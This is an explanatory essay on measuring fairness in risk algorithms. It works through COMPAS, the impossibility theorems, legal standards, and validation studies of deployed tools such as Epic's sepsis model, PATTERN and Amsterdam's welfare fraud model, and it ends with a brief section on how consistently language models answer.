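In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a widely used risk tool was biased against black defendants. The tool was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which was also at issue in *State v. Loomis*. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that the scores predicted equally well for black and white defendants, and both sides could support their claims with the same data.

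ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the reporters' method. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial cases and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, they found that about 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as having reoffended if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 "low", and ProPublica treated everyone above 4 as flagged.

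| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

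ProPublica emphasised the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Among people who did, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than black ones. Northpointe emphasised the positive predictive values, which are close for the two races. Chouldechova recounts that other researchers also checked calibration and found it held for both races. Replying to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that the test might look unbiased to judges, the main customers, but said it looked very different to a wrongly classified defendant.

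The difference remains when the threshold is raised from 4, which critics called too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as flags, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Longer criminal records do not account for all of the difference either. Chouldechova calculated that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

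ProPublica also made a mistake in its data. It dropped people whom it could not follow for two years but kept some of those who had reoffended, so its data contained too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The correction changes the positive predictive values, which depend on the mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among non-reoffenders or only among reoffenders, so ProPublica's main complaint, which was about those rates, still holds.

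COMPAS did fail one test, calibration by sex, which neither side made central. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted the Broward scores by sex and found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who read the scores the same way for both sexes would have been too harsh on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

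### Why the two sides could not both be satisfied

Chouldechova showed that the quantities in the dispute are tied together by a formula. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are pN people with the outcome. The tool flags all of them except the share it misses:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value is TP / (TP + FP). Solving that for the false positives gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

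Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so groups with different base rates have different false positive rates. The only exception is a tool whose flags are always right, which makes the middle factor zero.

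Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, it flags 70% of the people with the outcome, and 70% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

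More people in group A have the outcome, so the tool flags more people there. Three in ten flags are wrong in both groups, but group A has more wrong flags and fewer people without the outcome. A person without the outcome is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group.

An agency that wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. It could keep the positive predictive value at 70% and cut group A's false positive rate to 7.5%, but the tool would then miss 82.5% of the people in group A who have the outcome. It could not raise group B's false positive rate to 30% and keep 70% of flags correct, because the tool would have to catch 560 people with the outcome and group B has only 200. Or the agency could accept a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups. Then 70% of flags would be correct in group A and 37% in group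 B, so an official would need to know a person's group to interpret a flag.

Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may be the best of these options in some cases. With equal predictive values in Broward County, lowering the black false positive rate to match the white rate would have raised the black false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. She also shows that if a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants who do not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If each flag added 12 months, the Broward rates imply that black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

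### The Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan theorem

Chouldechova's formula is about flags. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, so an agency cannot avoid the conflict by abolishing the threshold. They ask for three things:

- calibration within groups, in the strict version;
- the same average score in each group among people who have the outcome;
- the same average score in each group among people who do not have it.

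The second and third conditions correspond to equal false negative and false positive rates. The theorem shows that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The theorem's assumptions are weak. The tool uses certain features of each person, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome whichever group they are in. This rules out no cases, because group membership can be one of the features. The tool may sort people into bins in any way, even partly at random. The theorem holds even if the tool has the true chance for every set of features, so better data about those chances would not remove the conflict. It applies equally to risk estimates made by human officials.

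The core of the proof is short. In a calibrated tool, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p

With a base rate of 50%, this simplifies to x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 20%, it becomes x = (1 − y) / 4. If x and y must be the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. This is perfect prediction, where everyone with the outcome has a score of 100% and everyone else has 0%. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One solution describes a useless tool that gives everybody the base rate.

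### How close a tool can come

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. A regulator could reasonably accept measures that are nearly equal, but Broward's base rates were too far apart for a calibrated tool to achieve even that without near-perfect predictions. If such a tool had given reoffenders of both races an average score of 60%, then by the equation above, the average score among people who did not reoffend would have been 42% for black people and 26% for white people.

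For flags, Chouldechova found that letting the two groups' positive predictive values differ by even 5 percentage points allows a wide range of error rates. By her formula, black defendants in Broward County could have had the same error rates as white defendants if 70% of the flags on black defendants had been correct, compared with 59% for white defendants. The formula does not show whether any tool could achieve this with the information available.

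Philosophers have also tried changing the conditions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose Spanning, a weaker condition than calibration that keeps some of its useful properties. They show that a tool can satisfy both Spanning and equal error rates in nontrivial cases. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, would compare only people who are alike in every respect except, say, race. The main objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, is that race may not be separable from everything else. If a bank refuses a black applicant because her income is lower, matching her with a white applicant on the same income assumes that income has nothing to do with race. A court that accepts matched comparisons has to decide which characteristics to match on, and its choice can determine the outcome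 of the case.

### Belief, action and the cost of mistakes

If a tool cannot satisfy every fairness measure, someone has to decide which ones matter. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that ProPublica and Northpointe were answering different questions. An official can use the positive predictive value to judge what to believe about a person the tool flags. Fairness is usually about what the official does, which also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In her example, a doctor treats a baby for rabies after a bat gets into the house, although infection is very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should likewise find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

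Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because it seems to show how a system weighs one kind of mistake against the other. In ProPublica's figures the ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. The system appears to have put more weight on avoiding the release of dangerous defendants when they were black, and on avoiding the detention of harmless defendants when they were white. Babic and Johnson King (2025), whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, likewise treat an unequal ratio as initial evidence that a decision maker does not care equally about both groups.

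Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. In the example, the ratio is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, although the tool catches the same share of people in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel take that point much further, arguing that error rates are poor measures of fairness because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group, even if officials treat every individual alike. Suppose, for example, that a judge knows everyone's true risk and detains anyone above 50%. In one group, 500 people have a 60% risk and 500 have a 20% risk. In the other, 200 people have a 60% risk and 800 have a 20% risk.

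| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 500 | 200 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 200 | 80 |
| All who would not have reoffended | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The judge has applied the same rule to everyone, but the false positive rate is three times as high in the first group. Raising the second group's rate to 33% would not clearly help anyone, because the judge would have to detain another 200 of its members whose risk is only 20%, while releasing people in the first group with the same risk.

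Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single threshold for the most accurate risk estimates available. The threshold should depend on the benefits and harms of the decision. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. Corbett-Davies and Goel admit this assumes detention harms everyone equally. If it harms black defendants more, a higher threshold for them may be justified, and the philosopher Robert Long argues for different thresholds in such cases. The approach also needs good risk estimates, which is a serious limitation for tools with an AUC around 0.7.

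Hellman concedes that error rates alone cannot show whether a system treats people equally, but she argues that a large difference in error rates between groups still gives officials two reasons to look harder. The data may be wrong in a way that disadvantages one group. Even if the data are right, the tool may compound an earlier injustice. If black people left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, a tool that uses education will rate them as more likely to reoffend because of those bad schools.

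### Coins in two rooms

Hedden argues that only calibration within groups, of the measures he considers, could be necessary for fairness. In his example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random into one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A tool reads the label, reports that chance as the score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Nobody could predict the flips better, and the tool does not use the room in its predictions.

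In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. Each room can expect 10 heads, so the base rates are equal. A tool scores each person by their coin's chance of heads and predicts heads when the score is above 50%. Its expected false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, its false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and its positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. Its selection rates also differ. If the tool is fair, as it seems to be, then none of these differences is enough to make a tool unfair. The example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, and Hedden thinks calibration matters because a score that meant different things in the two rooms would amount to treating people differently according to their room.

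The example does not show that a calibrated tool is fair. Hedden says that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that failing the other measures may still be evidence of unfairness. He also accepts that rooms differ from races, since nobody has suffered discrimination for being in room A. Critics rely on that difference. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the coin argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and the other measures may be necessary for some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosophers Lazar and Stone consider a tool unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its owners could improve it without unreasonable losses for others.

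Hu (2025) criticizes calibration itself, arguing that calibration for one pair of groups does not make a score mean the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a tool that is calibrated for black and white defendants may not be calibrated for men and women, or for young black women. Only a perfect tool would be calibrated for every possible group. The COMPAS scores for women support this objection. A court still has to choose which groups to check, and the law's protected characteristics are the obvious place to start.

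### What arrest records leave out

All of these calculations take the recorded outcomes as true, but arrest is only a proxy for reoffending. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the difference in base rates may partly reflect policing.

Differences in how often police catch reoffenders can have a large effect on a tool's scores, and the effect can be in an unexpected direction. If 400 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and police catch 75% of the reoffenders in the first group but 50% in the second, the recorded base rates are 30% and 20%. A tool calibrated to these records will give the first group higher scores on average, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

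Suppose a different tool treats the groups identically, flagging 70% of those who really reoffend and 20% of those who do not. Measured against the arrest records, its false positive rate would be 27% in the first group and 32.5% in the second, because every flagged reoffender whom the police missed counts as a false positive. The positive predictive values would be 52.5% and 35%. An auditor with only these records would conclude that the tool was unfair to the group that the police watched less closely. An analyst cannot detect bias in records by using calibration or error rates calculated from those same records.

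Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution. They note that developers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because differences in policing probably distort these arrests less than arrests for minor drug offences. Hellman cites a similar proposal. However, arrests for violent crime are rare, so an agency that predicts them to reduce bias should expect most of its flags to be wrong.

### Which measure the law asks for

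US discrimination law does not adopt any of the five measures as a complete test. The closest match is between selection rates and disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, whatever its purpose. This doctrine comes mainly from employment and housing statutes, so it does not cover every algorithmic decision.

Employers and software vendors often check for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule. They divide one group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get the job or the interview, by the rate of the group with the highest one, and treat a result below 80% as a warning. If a hiring tool picks 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 42 / 60 = 70%, which fails. If a low COMPAS score counts as the favourable result, the ratio for Broward County is 41.2% / 65.2% = 63%.

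*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices and misses some suspect ones. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the women's hiring rate is 60% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold. But hiring two more women would have made the rates equal, and chance could easily explain the gap. If the employer hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 84%, which is above the threshold, although chance could hardly produce that difference. The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If a bank refuses 5% of one group and 10% of another, it approves 95% and 90%. The ratio of the approval rates is about 95%, yet the bank refuses the second group twice as often.

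Disparate impact law prohibits only unjustified differences in selection rates, so showing a real difference is just the first step in a case. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a company could not require a high school diploma for promotion when the requirement excluded many black employees and had little to do with the job. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the requirement would have been lawful if the company had needed it to find people who could do the work. Calibration and positive predictive value are relevant to justification because they help show whether a score predicts performance equally well for each group. But they cannot justify a tool that predicts the wrong thing, such as the ratings of a prejudiced supervisor.

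Constitutional equal protection fits the measures even less well. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a claimant has had to show that the government acted with a discriminatory purpose, and unequal error rates do not establish one. Courts are also suspicious of any explicit use of race or sex. Equalising error rates usually means setting a different threshold for each group, so two people with the same score can be treated differently because of their race. This can make the remedy harder to defend than the original tool.

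Removing race and sex from the model does not resolve this, since accurate scores may depend on them. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and women so that women's scores are not too high. Hellman argues that the law permits more use of these traits than developers assume. A model could use race to set the weight given to other facts, for instance if unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants but not black ones. In her view this need not count as disparate treatment, and it could make the scores more accurate for both groups.

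Anyone who writes a bias audit into law, or tries to build a fair fraud model as Amsterdam did, must first choose a fairness measure. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS would have passed an audit that allowed a five-point difference in positive predictive value but failed one that allowed the same difference in false positive rates.

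## What validation studies of deployed tools reveal

A developer's error rate describes one version of a tool, tested on one group of people against one recorded outcome. Officials may use a later version on different people, and they may care about a different outcome from the one recorded. Researchers have tested several tools already in use at hospitals and public bodies, and some of the problems they found could not have shown up in the developers' figures.

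### A health algorithm that predicted cost

By 2019 many US health systems were using commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs should get extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one that affected millions of people. They found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Fixing the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

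The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Obermeyer explains in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is appealing because it sums up many health needs in one number, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. But black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

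Suppose two patients have the same illness, and a year's full treatment costs $10,000. One gets the full treatment, but the other lives far from a clinic and gets half. An algorithm that uses predicted cost to measure need will rate the second patient as half as needy, even if it predicts cost perfectly. Its developer could test it on a million new patients without finding this error, because the test would check its predictions against the same kind of cost data.

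To find this kind of mistake, a reviewer has to compare the scores with something other than the outcome the developer chose to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues used signs of uncontrolled illness. For a welfare fraud tool trained on caseworkers' findings, a reviewer could check how many of those findings were upheld on appeal.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers then tested the model on their own patients, and a team led by Andrew Wong published one of the best-known tests in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUCs from outside tests ranged from 0.47,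 slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest three reasons why the first model did worse in these hospitals than in Epic's own tests. First, one of its inputs was whether the patient was getting antibiotics. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so the model's measured accuracy partly reflected what doctors already knew. Second, Epic had tested the model against outcome labels that did not follow clinical criteria. Third, the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

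Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all made the adjustment. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it scored.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
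|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate among scored visits | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUCs were at least close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But a hospital could not have predicted its own results from Epic's figures. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its scored cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts than of Oregon's were correct, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

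The last row of the table affects the sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. The Vermont test of the PSA suggests that courts should do the same with their tools, since the PSA also had good results elsewhere. Local validation is less useful if it produces only an AUC. At Michigan, an AUC alone would not have shown how many patients the model never scores in time.

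### Outcomes that nobody observes

A hospital can usually find out whether a patient developed sepsis, whatever the model predicted. But a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases him, and a welfare agency learns whether a claim is fraudulent only if someone investigates it. When outcomes are known only for the cases selected by such decisions, researchers call it the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients.

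*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that unrecorded factors can affect both a judge's decision and the outcome, which makes it misleading to test a tool only on released defendants. The problem would be smaller if judges chose whom to release at random, or used only facts in the database. Suppose judges release young men with long records only when a relative comes to court and promises to get them to the next hearing. Most of them turn up. A tool trained on these cases learns that young men with long records are low-risk, because the database doesn't mention the relatives. Testing the tool on other released defendants wouldn't reveal the error, because the young men with long records in that group also had relatives who made the promise.

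### What can still be estimated

Suppose that judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police later rearrest 140 of them. Nobody knows how many of the 300 detained defendants would have been arrested if released, so the base rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14%, if none would have been, to 44%, if all would have been.

The same reasoning gives limits for a tool's positive predictive value. Suppose the tool flags 200 of the 1,000 people, and judges release 80 of them and detain 120. Police rearrest 32 of the 80. A vendor would report a predictive value of 32 / 80 = 40%, but the true value for all 200 could be from 32 / 200 = 16% to 152 / 200 = 76%. An analyst can narrow the range with an assumption. For example, if those detained are at least as risky as those released but no more than twice as risky, the range is 40% to 64%. A court can then ask whether the assumption is believable,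 which it can't do if the vendor reports only the 40%.

A single estimate for everyone requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two. Among people with the same recorded features, release must not depend on how they would have behaved, and every kind of person must have some chance of release. The analyst can then let the released people stand in for similar people in jail:

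| | Defendants | Released | Arrested again | Rate | Estimate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 400 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 120 |
| 25 and over | 600 | 500 | 80 | 16% | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 140 | 20% | 216 |

The estimated base rate is 21.6% rather than 20%, because judges detained more of the riskier age group. If the judges also relied on something not in the table, such as whether relatives came to court, the estimate is still wrong.

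The other assumption often fails too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes that it is rarely reasonable, because some cases look so clear that people always decide them the same way. If every judge detains men charged with a second armed robbery, even a very large database will contain no released men with that charge whose outcomes could be used to estimate what the detained men would have done.

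Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and their three co-authors avoided some of these assumptions in the 2017 paper and a 2018 study of bail by using differences in judges' release rates. Suppose a court assigns cases by rota, so that two judges see similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000, and police arrest 180 of them again. The strict judge releases 800 of 1,000, and police arrest 150 again. The analyst starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 100 to whom the tool gave the highest scores. If 45 of those 100 were arrested again, 135 arrests remain among the other 800. Selecting defendants this way matches the strict judge's release rate with 15 fewer arrests, and the analyst doesn't have to guess what a detained person would have done.

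This method can test only whether the tool would choose well among people whom a lenient judge released. It cannot show what would happen if the tool recommended releasing someone whom even that judge kept in jail, so it is poor evidence for a reform meant to reduce jail populations.

Welfare agencies can solve this more easily by investigating a random sample of the claims that the tool did not flag. If 5 of 500 such claims are fraudulent, the 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 30 to 230 missed frauds in every 10,000 unflagged claims. The range is wide, but without the sample the agency has no estimate. The drawback is that 495 honest people go through an investigation just to produce this estimate.

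### PATTERN by race and sex

Selective labels are less of an obstacle to testing prison tools, because most prisoners are eventually released and researchers can follow them. The US Justice Department's tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), sorts federal prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Their risk level affects how soon they can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn up to 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those at minimum or low risk can earn another 5 days.

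The First Step Act of 2018 requires annual revalidation of PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in federal prisons. As of January 2026, the latest revalidation listed by the Federal Bureau of Prisons was the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The institute's consultants followed 35,136 men and 5,157 women released between October 2018 and September 2019, and calculated their scores from old prison records. They counted as recidivism any return to federal custody or new arrest within three years, except arrests for most traffic offences. A separate scale predicts arrests for violence, and both scales have separate versions for men and women. The four AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, and the institute calls PATTERN a strong and valid predictor.

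The error rates, which count a medium or high risk score as a flag, are less reassuring. The table shows the results on the general scale, and its last column compares people with the same score.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value | Reoffending rate compared with white people of the same sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19% | 37% | 72% | |
| Black men | 41% | 23% | 66% | 6.6 points lower |
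| Hispanic men | 23% | 39% | 66% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American men | 41% | 25% | 83% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian men | 12% | 37% | 67% | 9.3 points lower |
| White women | 11% | 64% | 63% | |
| Black women | 13% | 57% | 54% | 7.9 points lower |
| Hispanic women | 9% | 69% | 57% | 4.4 points lower |
| Native American women | 11% | 64% | 80% | 11.1 points higher |

The table leaves out Asian women because the study had only 96 of them.

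When COMPAS was criticised for its false positive rates, the company could answer that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. That defence does not work for PATTERN's general scale, which wrongly flags black men more than twice as often as white men, and on which black men reoffend less often than white men with the same score. On the violence scale, however, black men's rate of arrest for violence is about 5 percentage points higher than that of white men with the same score. Whether the tool is too harsh on black men therefore depends partly on which kind of arrest it is predicting.

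For Native American men, the tool errs in both directions. It flags 41% of those who do not reoffend, and more than half of those it places at minimum or low risk do reoffend. A court could not learn this from the overall AUC. In *Ewert v. Canada*, Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, raised the related problem of tools that nobody had validated for Indigenous prisoners.

Error rates also differ by sex. The general scale misses 64% of the women who reoffend, compared with 30% of the men, partly because it flags few women. The low flagging rate helps women who hope to earn the extra credit. On the violence scale, only 32% of flagged men and 18% of flagged women had a new arrest for violence.

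The Justice Department has moved the boundaries between risk levels to reduce the racial effect. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced that it was working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconviction instead of rearrest. The institute thinks a different target might remove some of the differences, but as of 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready.

The tool the consultants tested also differs slightly from the one that prisons use. The consultants counted a prisoner on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as not enrolled, but the Bureau counts him as enrolled, which can change his score.

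### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to address bias before putting a tool into regular use, as Lighthouse Reports describes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025). The city's welfare department wanted a model, called Smart Check, to choose which benefit applications to investigate, so that it could investigate fewer people and find more applications with problems. The city gave reporters several versions of the model and ran the reporters' tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing.

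The city trained the model on past investigations. The model used 15 features, none of which was sex or ethnicity, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers using the old process flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

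The city then chose to measure fairness by the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. Officials reasoned that an unnecessary investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. The measure is also practical because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also have needed to know how many unflagged applications were sound.

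Investigators tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Lighthouse's figures for this model show how much depends on the measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
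| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

In the first three rows, the model treated non-Dutch applicants more harshly. By the last row, a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant than for a non-Dutch one.

The old process was also biased, but against different groups. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants somewhat less often than Dutch ones. Replacing caseworkers with the first model would have shifted wrongful investigations to other people.

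To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else, and it did the reverse among the other applications. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. But the gap in positive predictive value grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct.

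Lighthouse overstates when it says that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed. The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a poor model can still improve on several together. An auditor who had looked only at nationality in the Amsterdam figures would have missed the change for parents.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, while the share that found something barely changed. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and is easy to fix. It has no simple explanation for the reversed bias. Chance may have played a part, since the pilot lasted only three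 months.

In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use since September 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials had followed emerging best practices and spent heavily on the project. They had also chosen their measure and goals in advance, which gave them a rule for judging the result. But the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could not tell whether caseworkers would have done better on the same applications. Randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers would have let the city compare the two.

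### Drift and updates

A tool that passes a local test can still lose accuracy later if the people it scores, their behaviour or the way officials record that behaviour changes while the model stays the same. This is called drift. The PATTERN consultants applied the same version of the tool to successive groups of released prisoners. Among those released in the year to September 2018, Black women reoffended 6.9 points less often than white women with the same score. The gap grew to 7.9 points for the next year's releases. Chance could explain one change of that size, but the institute describes the problem as continuing to worsen.

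A tool can also change the outcomes used to test it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, among other criteria. If alerts make doctors order more of both, more flagged patients will meet the definition, and the model will look more accurate than it is. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not risen. Similarly, investigators in a benefits office may search flagged files harder and find more mistakes in them.

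When a tool is updated, the new version may need a new test. Justice Department consultants who reviewed PATTERN for a January 2021 report found mistakes in its scoring and in the data behind it, and the department rebuilt the tool. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts three versions since 2019 and dates the current one, 1.3, to May 2022. A prisoner who disputes a score from 2021 needs evidence about the version in use then.

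Several versions may also be in use at once. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations used its second sepsis model and more than 100 still used the first. Each hospital that adjusts the second model to its own patients then has a slightly different version. A contract or court order that refers only to "the Epic sepsis model" does not identify which version was tested, so a reviewer should ask for the version number, the date of any local adjustment and the threshold in use on the day of the decision.

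### Language models that change their answers

With a checklist such as the PSA, the same facts always produce the same score. A large language model can give a different answer when someone repeats the same request, because it normally generates its words partly at random. An employer who uses one to screen applications therefore needs to know how often it is right and how often it gives the same answer when an application is resubmitted.

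*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test had 136 sets of four closely related questions, and each model was asked each question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, an estimate of how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

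If each attempt were independent and had a 97% chance of success, the chance of getting all 16 answers right would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models did better because their mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Models with similar scores on single attempts could differ widely when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the first measure and 29.4 points on the second.

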